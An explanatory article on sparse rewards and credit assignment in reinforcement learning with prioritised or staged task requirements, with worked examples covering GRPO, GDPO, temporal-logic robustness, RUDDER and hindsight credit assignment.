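# Sparse rewards and credit assignment in reinforcement learning with hierarchical task specifications

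## Rewards, policies and tasks made of prioritised requirements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high score. The score is built up from rewards, which are numbers a designer assigns to what happens while the agent acts. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies use the same methods on language models. Rewards are often sparse, meaning they are zero at almost every step and perhaps arrive only at the end. The agent then faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of its many actions caused a later outcome, and by how much. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961.

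Sparse rewards and credit assignment both become harder to handle when a task has many parts. A requirement is one condition a task imposes, such as "never hit the wall". A task specification is the full set of requirements, including any ordering by importance or time. For example, a delivery robot should avoid hurting bystanders, deliver the parcel and preferably not shake it, and most people would rank those requirements in that order. However, the learning algorithm usually works from a single numerical reward.

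### The basic terms

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The state, $s$, is the current situation, here the room temperature. The action, $a$, is the agent's choice to have the heater on or off. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. "Turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F" is a policy. After each action the room warms or cools, and the agent receives a reward, $r$, which here is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. An untrained thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. With practice, its policy shifts towards actions that were followed by more reward.

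An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game of chess or a lap of a track. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the current action and chance.

The agent's objective is the return, $G_t$, which is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

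$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends and favours reaching the goal quickly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Values in between set a rough time horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ and ten steps a second the agent looks about two seconds ahead. Discounting matters for tasks that give a reward only at the end, because even at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away is worth only about 0.05.

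Two further quantities describe how well things are going. The value function, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect on average from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for finishing a lap and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If it finishes 60% of the time after reaching a certain bend, the value of the state at the start of the bend is 0.6. If braking there raises the chance of finishing to 75%, braking has an advantage of +0.15, and if accelerating lowers it to 20%, accelerating has an advantage of −0.4.

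### How the advantage drives learning

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and then changes the parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The larger the advantage, the larger the change. Credit assignment happens in the advantage estimate, so a bad estimate can make the wrong action more likely.

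The estimate commonly comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the value function. A critic is awkward to use with language models. Lambert treats the prompt as the state and the model's whole answer as the action. The answer usually gets one reward, normally without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), even though the model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for doing without the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation, and it has to be accurate at every token even though usually only the last token receives a score.

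*DeepSeekMath* proposed a substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm takes one question and samples a group of answers to it from the current model, 64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments. A reward model or a fixed rule scores each answer. The group's own average then serves as the yardstick that the critic would have supplied:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

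Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group (not the return $G_t$), and $\hat{A}_i$ is the estimated advantage of answer $i$. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the rule without dividing by the standard deviation. In both versions, the update reinforces answers that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it.

If 16 of 64 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58; right answers count for more because they are rarer here. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem. If all 64 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the comparison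 provides no learning signal.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The thermostat's reward is dense because it gives information at most steps. A chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else has a sparse reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions between states whose reward exceeds the ordinary level, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards if this share is above zero but far below one. The definition sets no exact cut-off, but it allows one task to be sparser than another.

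Sparsity in this sense predicts difficulty less well than it seems to, as *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also argues. A four-square maze with a reward only at the exit is easy, because random moves soon reach the exit. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) raises a different objection, that the usual definitions cover how often a reward arrives but not what it depends on. A reward may depend on something that happened much earlier in the episode. A dense reward may also be unhelpful, because it can arrive at every step and still rank the available actions wrongly.

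Sparse rewards differ from delayed rewards, though writers often conflate the two. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish them by how much the agent's actions affect the outcome. If rewards are merely delayed, actions may affect the outcome quite often, but the reward arrives late. With sparse rewards, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases. A long task that gives a reward only on completion can easily have both problems.

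*T1* (2026) describes a recent example, in which language-model agents learn to carry out long tasks at a computer's command line. A reward for solving the whole task gave zero to every failed attempt, including those that had met some of the requirements, and complete successes were too rare to learn from. The training instead used separate automatic checks for individual requirements and rewarded the number of checks that an attempt passed. An attempt that passes six checks out of ten now scores higher than one that passes two, whereas both scored zero under the old reward. *T1* calls this reward dense, but uses the term slightly loosely, because the checks grade an attempt more finely but need not give a reward at every step.

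### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers call a task specification hierarchical for two unrelated reasons. It may contain a priority order, which ranks requirements by importance. For example, avoiding harm to bystanders may come before delivering the parcel, which comes before a smooth ride. Or it may be a staged specification, which divides the task into subtasks to be done in some order. Pignatelli and colleagues mention a standard test of the staged kind, the key-to-door task, in which the agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door.

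Stages apply one at a time, since the agent cannot open the door until it has the key, whereas requirements in a priority order can all apply at once. If those requirements conflict, the order determines which takes precedence. A task can have both structures. The delivery robot has to collect the parcel before it can deliver it, and during both stages a bystander's safety matters more than speed.

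Hierarchical control differs from a hierarchical task specification in that the hierarchy belongs to the agent. *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a higher-level policy that selects subtasks and a lower-level policy that learns to carry out each one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) presents the most widely adopted formalism, options. An option is a small policy together with a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it stops, so "walk to the door" might be one option and "turn the handle" another. The hierarchy in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) is also one of control, although the title may suggest ranked requirements. It has separate rewards for the policy that chooses options and for the policies that execute them.

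An agent with levels suits a staged task but is not necessary for one, and it is even less necessary for a task whose requirements are ordered by priority. A single policy without levels can learn a task with strictly ranked requirements, as in the following example.

### A car that must avoid walls, finish a lap and drive comfortably

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, motivate their method with a driving task. A car drives around a closed track between walls. Its state consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of rotation. Each action consists of a desired speed and a steering angle. The task has seven requirements in three classes.

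| Class | Requirement | When it should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The car never collides with a wall | At every step |
| Target | The car completes one lap in bounded time | Once |
| Comfort | The car keeps close to the centre of the track | As often as possible |
| Comfort | Its speed stays above a minimum | As often as possible |
| Comfort | Its speed stays below a maximum | As often as possible |
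| Comfort | Its steering angle stays within a comfortable limit | As often as possible |
| Comfort | Its commands change smoothly from one step to the next | As often as possible |

Safety takes priority over the target, and the target takes priority over comfort. Berducci and colleagues call this a partial order because the five comfort requirements are not ranked among themselves. A collision invalidates the whole episode, and the car fails its task if it doesn't finish the lap, but the task still counts as accomplished if the ride is uncomfortable throughout.

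The requirements conflict in a tight turn, because a car that stays within its comfortable steering angle can only follow wide arcs. In a simple geometric model that ignores tyre slip, the radius of the turn is the distance between the axles divided by the tangent of the steering angle. For example, a model car with 0.3 metres between its axles and a comfort limit of 10 degrees can turn no tighter than a radius of about 1.7 metres. If the track calls for a radius of 1 metre, the car needs to steer at about 17 degrees, and at 10 it runs wide towards the outer wall. Stopping would avoid a crash, but it would break the minimum speed requirement and leave the lap unfinished. A car that obeys both comfort requirements, on steering and minimum speed, therefore crashes. Safety and finishing the lap rank above comfort, so the best driver steers harder than is comfortable.

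A reward equal to the number of satisfied requirements could favour a parked car over one that completes a lap, even though the task is to drive a lap. A car parked in the middle of the track meets five of the seven requirements: it hits nothing, keeps to the centre, stays below the maximum speed, and neither steers sharply nor jerks the controls. A car that gets round the track by steering hard and braking abruptly may meet fewer. Rubrics, the weighted checklists by which a judge scores a language model's answers, have the same problem.

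Berducci and colleagues begin with a much plainer base reward, which defines the task before they add others to speed up learning. It is 1 when the car completes the lap and 0 at every other step. The episode ends when the car finishes, crashes or runs out of time, so a car that crashes loses its chance of the reward but receives no separate penalty. The base reward does not include comfort. Their method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), adds rewards that reflect all seven requirements in order of importance.

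Two questions remain. How can an agent that starts out steering at random learn to drive from a reward it may not receive once in thousands of attempts? And if the designer adds more frequent rewards to help, does the agent still learn the intended task?

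## Why many requirements make reward rare and uninformative

A task can have a sparse reward even when every part of it is easy. If the agent receives a reward only when all the requirements hold at once, each added requirement gives it another way to miss the reward. For example, if each of $n$ requirements holds in 80% of attempts, independently of the others, the agent receives the reward with probability $0.8^n$.

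| Requirements | Attempts in which all hold | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 9% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The two right-hand columns matter for GRPO, which learns by comparing answers to the same question. With 20 requirements and groups of 8, about 91% of groups contain no complete success, so all their answers score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Larger groups help, but a group of 64 takes eight times as much compute as a group of 8, and with 40 requirements it still almost always contains no complete success. This happens even though the answers meet 80% of the requirements on average, however long the list is.

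Requirements are seldom independent in practice. Suppose each of 20 requirements holds with probability 0.95 in half of the attempts and 0.65 in the other half. The average is still 0.8, but all 20 now hold in about 18% of attempts, compared with 1.2% if the requirements were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the worse half. If the requirements always hold or fail together, all of them hold in 80% of attempts, however many there are. Conflicts between requirements make reward rarer. If each of five requirements fails in a fifth of attempts and no two ever fail together, every attempt fails one requirement and none earns the reward. The car in the tight turn faces such a conflict, since steering comfortably makes a crash more likely.

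Tests of language models also show a gap between meeting individual criteria and meeting all of them. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) gave models 75 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. An answer passed only if it met every criterion. The best model on their June 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the time. With 20 independent criteria, a 4.4% failure rate on each would produce about the same pass rate.

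### Three ways to turn many scores into one reward

The aggregation is the rule that combines the requirements into one reward. It determines how much the reward changes when the agent gets better at one requirement. We can measure this change with a derivative. Let $p_i$ be the probability that requirement $i$ holds.

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every requirement holds and 0 otherwise. For independent requirements, its average value $R$ is the product of the probabilities:

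$$R = \prod_j p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

When the agent is rewarded only for meeting every requirement, the derivative of expected reward with respect to the probability of meeting one requirement is the probability of meeting all the others. With 20 requirements, each met independently with probability 0.8, this derivative is 0.014. If the agent always fails one of the others, the derivative is zero, so a robot that never delivers its parcel gets no more reward for learning to avoid bystanders.

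The minimum rule makes the reward equal to the lowest score. It needs graded scores, $s_i$, that reflect how well each requirement holds, because the minimum of scores that are all 0 or 1 is just the all-or-nothing reward again. Leaving ties aside,

$$R = \min_j s_j, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i \text{ is the lowest score} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

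The agent therefore gets a signal about its worst requirement and no other.

A weighted sum gives each requirement a fixed weight, $w_i$:

$$R = \sum_j w_j p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial p_i} = w_i$$

Progress on a requirement now earns the same reward whether or not the others hold, so the agent can learn each one from the start. However, the agent can also compensate for failing an important requirement by satisfying easier ones.

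For example, suppose the delivery robot avoids endangering bystanders in 90% of trips, delivers the parcel in 10% and keeps it steady in 50%, and that these outcomes are independent. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the minimum rule, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 are graded scores rather than probabilities. The table gives the reward and how much it grows if one of the three probabilities or scores rises by 0.1.

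| Rule | Reward now | Gain from safer driving | Gain from more deliveries | Gain from a steadier ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The all-or-nothing reward and the minimum both favour work on deliveries, where the robot is weakest. The weighted sum favours work on safety because safety has the largest weight. A robot that never leaves its parking space scores zero under the first two rules, but its weighted sum is 0.70, higher than the working robot's 0.58, because it does not endanger anyone or shake anything.

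With an all-or-nothing reward, a robot cannot make up for failing one requirement by meeting the others on the same trip, but successful trips can still make up for failed ones. For example, a reckless robot might deliver every parcel, keep half of them steady, endanger bystanders on 40% of trips and succeed completely on 30%. Its average reward would be almost seven times the current robot's, even though it would be four times as likely to endanger someone.

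Mehta and colleagues used an equal-weight version of the sum to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The reward was the fraction of criteria that an answer met, as judged by another model. On prompts held back from training, the average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. If each criterion were met independently at the starting rate, only about one answer in 32,000 would meet all 19 criteria (the median number per prompt), so an all-or-nothing reward would have provided almost nothing to learn from. They didn't test this directly, because they didn't train a comparison model with an all-or-nothing reward. The result also comes from a single training run by Surge AI, a company that supplies training data.

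### Robustness, a graded score for logical requirements

Robotics researchers often use the minimum rule because it comes with a precise language for requirements. Signal temporal logic (STL) starts from inequalities about the state, such as "the car is more than 0.2 metres from the wall", and combines them with operators such as "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". The robustness of a formula, $\rho$, is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines it as roughly the distance by which the trajectory could change before the verdict flips. The main rules are

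$$\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big)$$

$$\rho(\text{always } \varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\text{eventually } \varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t)$$

An "and" fails if either part fails, so its margin is the smaller of the two parts' margins. "Always" is an "and" over every time step, so its margin is the smallest at any step. "Eventually" needs only one good moment, so its margin is the largest at any step. These rules keep the margin positive when the requirements are met and negative when they are not. Adding margins can get the sign wrong. For example, margins of +3 and −1 add up to +2 even though one requirement has failed.

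Suppose the car's distances from the wall at four moments are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The margins above 0.2 metres are 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so "always more than 0.2 metres from the wall" has a robustness of 0.1, the smallest margin. The car covers 40% of the lap before time runs out, so "eventually complete the lap" has a robustness of −0.6. The robustness of the two requirements together is the lower value, −0.6.

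The score stays at −0.6 whether the car keeps further from the wall next time or touches it, which lowers the safety margin to −0.2. This is called masking, where one requirement hides what happens to the others. Here, an unfinished lap hides a collision. The choice of units can make masking worse. On a 50-metre track, measuring the missing distance in metres turns −0.6 into −30, and the lap then masks almost any failure measured in centimetres.

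The same problem, called locality, occurs over time because a single moment can determine the score. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) gives an example in which a value should eventually lie between 5 and 10. The margins at three moments are −1, 1 and 2, so the robustness is 2, the largest margin. Improving the first margin from −1 to 1.9 would not change the robustness.

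### Attempts to make robustness easier to learn from

Robustness also depends on the whole trajectory, so an agent may have to wait until the end of the episode for its score. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) accepted this delay in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. Their truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL) works on finite trajectories of any length and makes time limits optional. STL requires a time limit on every temporal operator, which is awkward for tasks where the exact time doesn't matter, such as a robot putting a beer in the fridge. In TLTL, a designer can write "eventually reach the goal and stay there, and always avoid both obstacles", and the robustness rules turn this specification into a reward.

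Their learning algorithm converted the final robustness into a weight for the whole trajectory, giving better trajectories more weight. It used that weight to adjust the policy at every time step, so it reinforced a poor move in a good trajectory as much as the moves that made the trajectory good.

In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), Balakrishnan and Deshmukh objected to this equal treatment of all states. They split the trajectory into short windows, 15 steps long in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. For a formula of the form "always $\varphi$", each step's reward is the robustness of $\varphi$ over the rest of its window. A wobble of the pole then affects the rewards of nearby steps instead of a single total that comes much later.

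The windows solve the timing problem but create two others. Because the agent adds up the rewards from all the steps, large margins at most steps can outweigh a violation at one of them, so the reward no longer strictly enforces "always". A 15-step window is also too short to show whether the agent did something it had 30 steps to do. Masking within a window depends on how the designer scores "and". For the pole, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh replaced the minimum with multiplication, which lets every part affect the score but weakens the signal about one part whenever the others score badly.

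*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with the dependence on history in another way, replacing the unknown final robustness with an interval that must contain it. For example, if the car's smallest margin so far is 0.1, the final robustness of "always keep clear of the wall" can be at most 0.1 and may be lower.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates the formula into an automaton instead of using robustness as the reward. The automaton is a set of states and transitions that records which obligations are open and how long each has been running. The agent sees this record along with the state of the environment, so it doesn't need to remember the whole past. When an "and" creates several obligations, the reward averages over them, so the agent can earn something for meeting only some. A policy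 that earns the maximum return satisfies the formula with probability 1. A policy that earns less may not, because the average lets one obligation compensate for another.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks. The agent had to move a cart, hand or robot arm past position 3 and then past −3 without going beyond 6 in either direction. A fuller version also required it to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. They also trained comparison agents on the robustness score, updated at every step, with either a list of past observations or a recurrent network as memory. On the fuller version, these agents did much worse than the automaton method, which satisfied the formula in all or nearly all test episodes. Because the comparison agents differed in both memory and reward, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from masking. A variant without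 graded margins satisfied the formula about as often as the full method, which suggests that a clear record of open obligations mattered more than a finely graded score.

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use geometry instead. Before training, an existing method computes a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside satisfies the formula. In the version with a round cross-section, the reward at time $t$ is

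$$r_t = k\,\big(\text{radius}(t) - \text{distance from the centre}(t)\big)$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. It is positive inside the tube, highest at the centre and negative outside. The agent gets this signal at every step and needs only its position and the time. But the tube fixes one way of doing the task, so the agent also loses reward for valid routes that lie outside it.

Jagabathula and colleagues also offer a box-shaped tube, whose reward is a weighted sum of separate scores for each dimension. This reward can be positive even when the agent has left the tube. For example, if two dimensions each have a weight of 1, an agent that is 0.5 inside the limits in one and 0.2 outside them in the other still gets +0.3.

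### Keeping the requirements separate during learning

A single reward makes it hard to tell which requirement has improved or failed, even when the reward is a plain sum. Suppose there are 20 independent requirements that each hold with probability 0.8, and a change to the policy raises one of them to 0.9. With an all-or-nothing reward, it takes about 47,000 attempts with each policy before the old and new success rates differ by two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If the reward is the fraction of requirements met, it takes about 2,500 attempts per policy. Recording the changed requirement separately reduces this to 100, because the other 19 no longer add noise.

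One way to use the separate scores is to give the critic a separate output for each requirement. Each output predicts how well the agent will do on that requirement from the current state, and yields its own advantage. For a weighted sum, the combined advantage is

$$A(s,a) = \sum_i w_i A_i(s,a)$$

Braking before a bend might have an advantage of +0.15 for finishing the lap and −0.10 for comfort. If both weights are 1, an ordinary critic would estimate only the total, +0.05. Using a separate output for each requirement leaves the true total unchanged, but shows how much each requirement contributes and gives each output a simpler quantity to predict.

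The expected value of the minimum or the all-or-nothing reward cannot be calculated from the separate values of each requirement. If two requirements each hold half the time, both values are 0.5, but the probability that both hold at once can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

GRPO has no critic, but it can normalise each requirement's reward separately. Usually, though, it adds the rewards first and then compares each answer's total with the group average. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music notation into programs, points out that a reward that varies widely can then dominate the total, even if the designer meant the others to count.

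In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a further loss of information in GRPO. Suppose a task has two requirements and a group has two answers, one that meets both requirements and one that meets neither. GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage as if it had met only one requirement, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Their method, GDPO, compares the answers on each requirement separately and then adds the results, so the better answer gets twice the advantage it would get for meeting only one. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions to keep them from growing as requirements are added.

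Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO recovers a signal when all the totals are equal. It can do so with three requirements, but not with two equally weighted ones, because an answer that does better on one must do worse on the other by the same amount, and the two normalised scores cancel. Suppose the first of four answers meets only requirement A, the second only B, and the last two only C. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. Separate normalisation gives the first two about +0.15 and the last two about −0.15 before the final rescaling, because fewer answers met A or B. It therefore favours requirements that few answers in the group meet, which may not be the important ones. A requirement that no answer meets still contributes nothing.

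In their main test, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
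| 3 billion parameters | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |

They also tried the simpler remedy of not dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model then never learned the format, scoring 0% on it.

The results were less even in mathematics, where models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 23.1% after training with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO. It had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss of accuracy while making the answers far shorter. For two larger models, GRPO was more accurate on some of the other tests, by less than one percentage point each time.

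## How a delayed reward is traced back to earlier actions

Scoring each requirement separately shows which requirement failed, but not which action caused the failure. If the car hits the wall, its last steering command may have been the best one available, and the mistake may have been entering the bend too fast two seconds earlier. Minsky pointed out in 1961 that a single success depends on a very large number of decisions, and the credit has to be divided among them. Pignatelli and colleagues identify three obstacles to dividing it.

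Hundreds of actions may separate a decision from its result, which makes the reward hard to trace. Several routes may also lead to the same outcome, so that no single action was necessary. Pignatelli and colleagues call these transpositions, the chess term for reaching one position by different orders of moves. Finally, many actions barely affect the outcome. In an example from Pignatelli and colleagues, the agent's first move alone determines whether it will reach the reward, and a method that credits every move equally also reinforces the irrelevant moves that follow.

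### Whole-episode returns and one-step updates

The simplest method updates the critic only after the episode ends. If the agent passed through state $s_t$ and went on to collect a return of $G_t$, the critic's estimate $V(s_t)$ moves a small fraction, $\alpha$, of the way towards $G_t$. These Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, because the return is the quantity the critic predicts. But they are noisy, because the return also depends on every later action and chance event. If one action gives the car a 61% chance of finishing the lap and another gives it 60%, it takes about 19,000 laps with each action before the difference reaches two standard errors.

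A temporal-difference (TD) update does not wait. It compares the critic's estimate with the reward that has just arrived plus the estimate for the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The TD error, $\delta_t$, is positive if the step turned out better than the critic predicted. The update includes the randomness of only one step, so it is less noisy than an update based on the full return. However, the target includes the critic's estimate of the next state's value, so the update is biased until that estimate is correct.

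The other drawback is that learning is slow. Suppose the agent passes through the same states in every episode, receives a single reward of 1 after 300 steps, and starts with all estimates at zero. The first success changes only the estimate for the last state, and the second also changes the one before it. The first state's estimate does not change until about the 300th success, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it takes about 3,000 successes to get halfway to the correct value.

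Neural networks speed up credit assignment somewhat, because an update to one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Delay still hurts both temporal-difference (TD) and Monte Carlo methods. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay, as can the number of states whose Monte Carlo estimates a delayed reward affects.

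Most practical systems mix the two. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the TD errors that follow an action, and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the one-step error, while $\lambda = 1$ gives the whole-episode return minus the critic's estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a signal 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.002, and one 300 steps away about $10^{-8}$, so early in training a success at step 300 gives the agent almost no information about its first 200 actions.

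Credit assignment improves as the critic learns. Once the critic can predict that a car leaving the last bend safely will probably finish, the positive TD error occurs at the bend rather than at the finishing line, and the actions just before the bend get the credit. But the method still bases credit on closeness in time, which *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) calls naive. In the key-to-door task, picking up the key may matter far more than the long walk that follows it.

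### Paying the reward when the prospects change

Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method, also called RUDDER, moves the reward to an earlier point in the episode. It trains a network with a memory for sequences, an LSTM, to predict an episode's return from its states and actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the network trains on finished episodes whose returns are known. Each step then receives a new reward equal to the change in the prediction. If the predictions are perfect, the expected new reward is

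$$r'_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

where $Q$ is the action value under the original, delayed reward.

Suppose an agent in the key-to-door task starts with a 10% chance of success. Picking up the key at step 20 raises the chance to 70%, and opening the door at step 300 makes success certain. The original reward was 1 at step 300. The new rewards are 0.1 at the first step, 0.6 for the key and 0.3 for the door, which also add up to 1. In another episode, the agent picks up the key but drops it down a well at step 150. It receives 0.1, then 0.6, then −0.7, for a total of zero. Picking up the key earns the same credit in both episodes, even though the second one failed.

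With perfect predictions, no action changes the expected sum of later rewards, because the agent is rewarded immediately for each change in expected return. It can then compare actions by their average immediate reward. Poor predictions slow learning but don't change which policies are best, as long as the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode, because every policy then keeps the same expected return. Potential-based shaping instead keeps the final reward and adds others to it.

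The guarantee holds only when $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving a reward from step 300 to step 20 would raise its value at the start from 0.049 to 0.82, so an agent might come to prefer a different policy. The predictor can also fail to credit the action that mattered. If the final state includes an inventory that lists the key, the predictor can use the inventory to predict success and give no credit to the step where the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

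On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than TD($\lambda$) or reward-shaping methods. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, also improved scores on Atari video games, with the largest gains in games with delayed rewards.

Later methods simplify the predictor. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that directly learns a reward for each state and action, so that the rewards sum as closely as possible to the episode's return. Another saves computation by fitting the return from a random selection of steps. The simplest, IRCR, spreads the return evenly, so each of 300 steps gets 1/300 of it. This doesn't show which step mattered within one episode, but over many episodes a useful action occurs in successes more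 often than a useless one, so it receives more reward on average.

### Asking which actions the successes have in common

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the usual question. A value function predicts what will happen after an action. They start from the outcome and estimate how likely it is that the agent took a particular action earlier. This probability is the hindsight distribution, $h(a \mid s_t, s_k)$, for action $a$ in state $s_t$ given that the agent later reached state $s_k$. Dividing it by the policy's ordinary probability for the action gives the weight on each later reward:

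$$Q(s_t,a) \approx \hat{r}(s_t,a) + \sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t}\,\frac{h(a \mid s_t, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}\,r_k$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the estimated immediate reward. A ratio of 1 means the action was no more common before this outcome than usual, so it probably had no influence. A ratio above 1 increases the action's share of the reward, and a ratio below 1 reduces it.

The car from the first section can be used to check the arithmetic. Of the laps in which it reaches a certain bend, it finishes 60% overall, 75% when it brakes and 20% when it accelerates. If those are its only options, it must brake about 73% of the time. It braked in 91% of the finished laps, however. The ratio for braking is 0.91/0.73, or 1.25, and multiplying the overall 60% by 1.25 gives the 75% finish rate. It accelerated in 27% of the laps that reached the bend and 9% of the finished ones, a ratio of one third, which gives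 the 20% finish rate.

Unlike credit weighted by $\lambda$, the ratio doesn't shrink merely because the outcome is far away, but it is hard to estimate. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that the usual approach trains a second model to guess, from the state and the later outcome, which action the agent took. That model needs examples of the outcome, and its errors grow when the policy rarely takes the action, because the estimate then divides by a very small number. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their algorithms only on small illustrative tasks.

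### The same problem in language-model agents

GRPO's single advantage per answer is a bigger problem for language-model agents, because an agent's "answer" is a whole trajectory of searches, clicks and commands. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for such agents, found that in both training and evaluation, a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by building signals for individual steps.

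Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also fault GRPO for comparing each attempt with the group's average from the start of the task, even for steps near the end. An agent that has already found the right product in an online shop may have a 90% chance of success, but GRPO still measures its next click against an average success rate of perhaps 30%.

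HCAPO, introduced in March 2026, adapts the hindsight ratio so that it needs no second model. After an attempt succeeds, the algorithm inserts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. It divides each action's probability by the average for the whole attempt, limits extreme values, and multiplies the result by the final reward. It then adds the normalised score to the ordinary GRPO advantage. A mask removes negative corrections from successful attempts.

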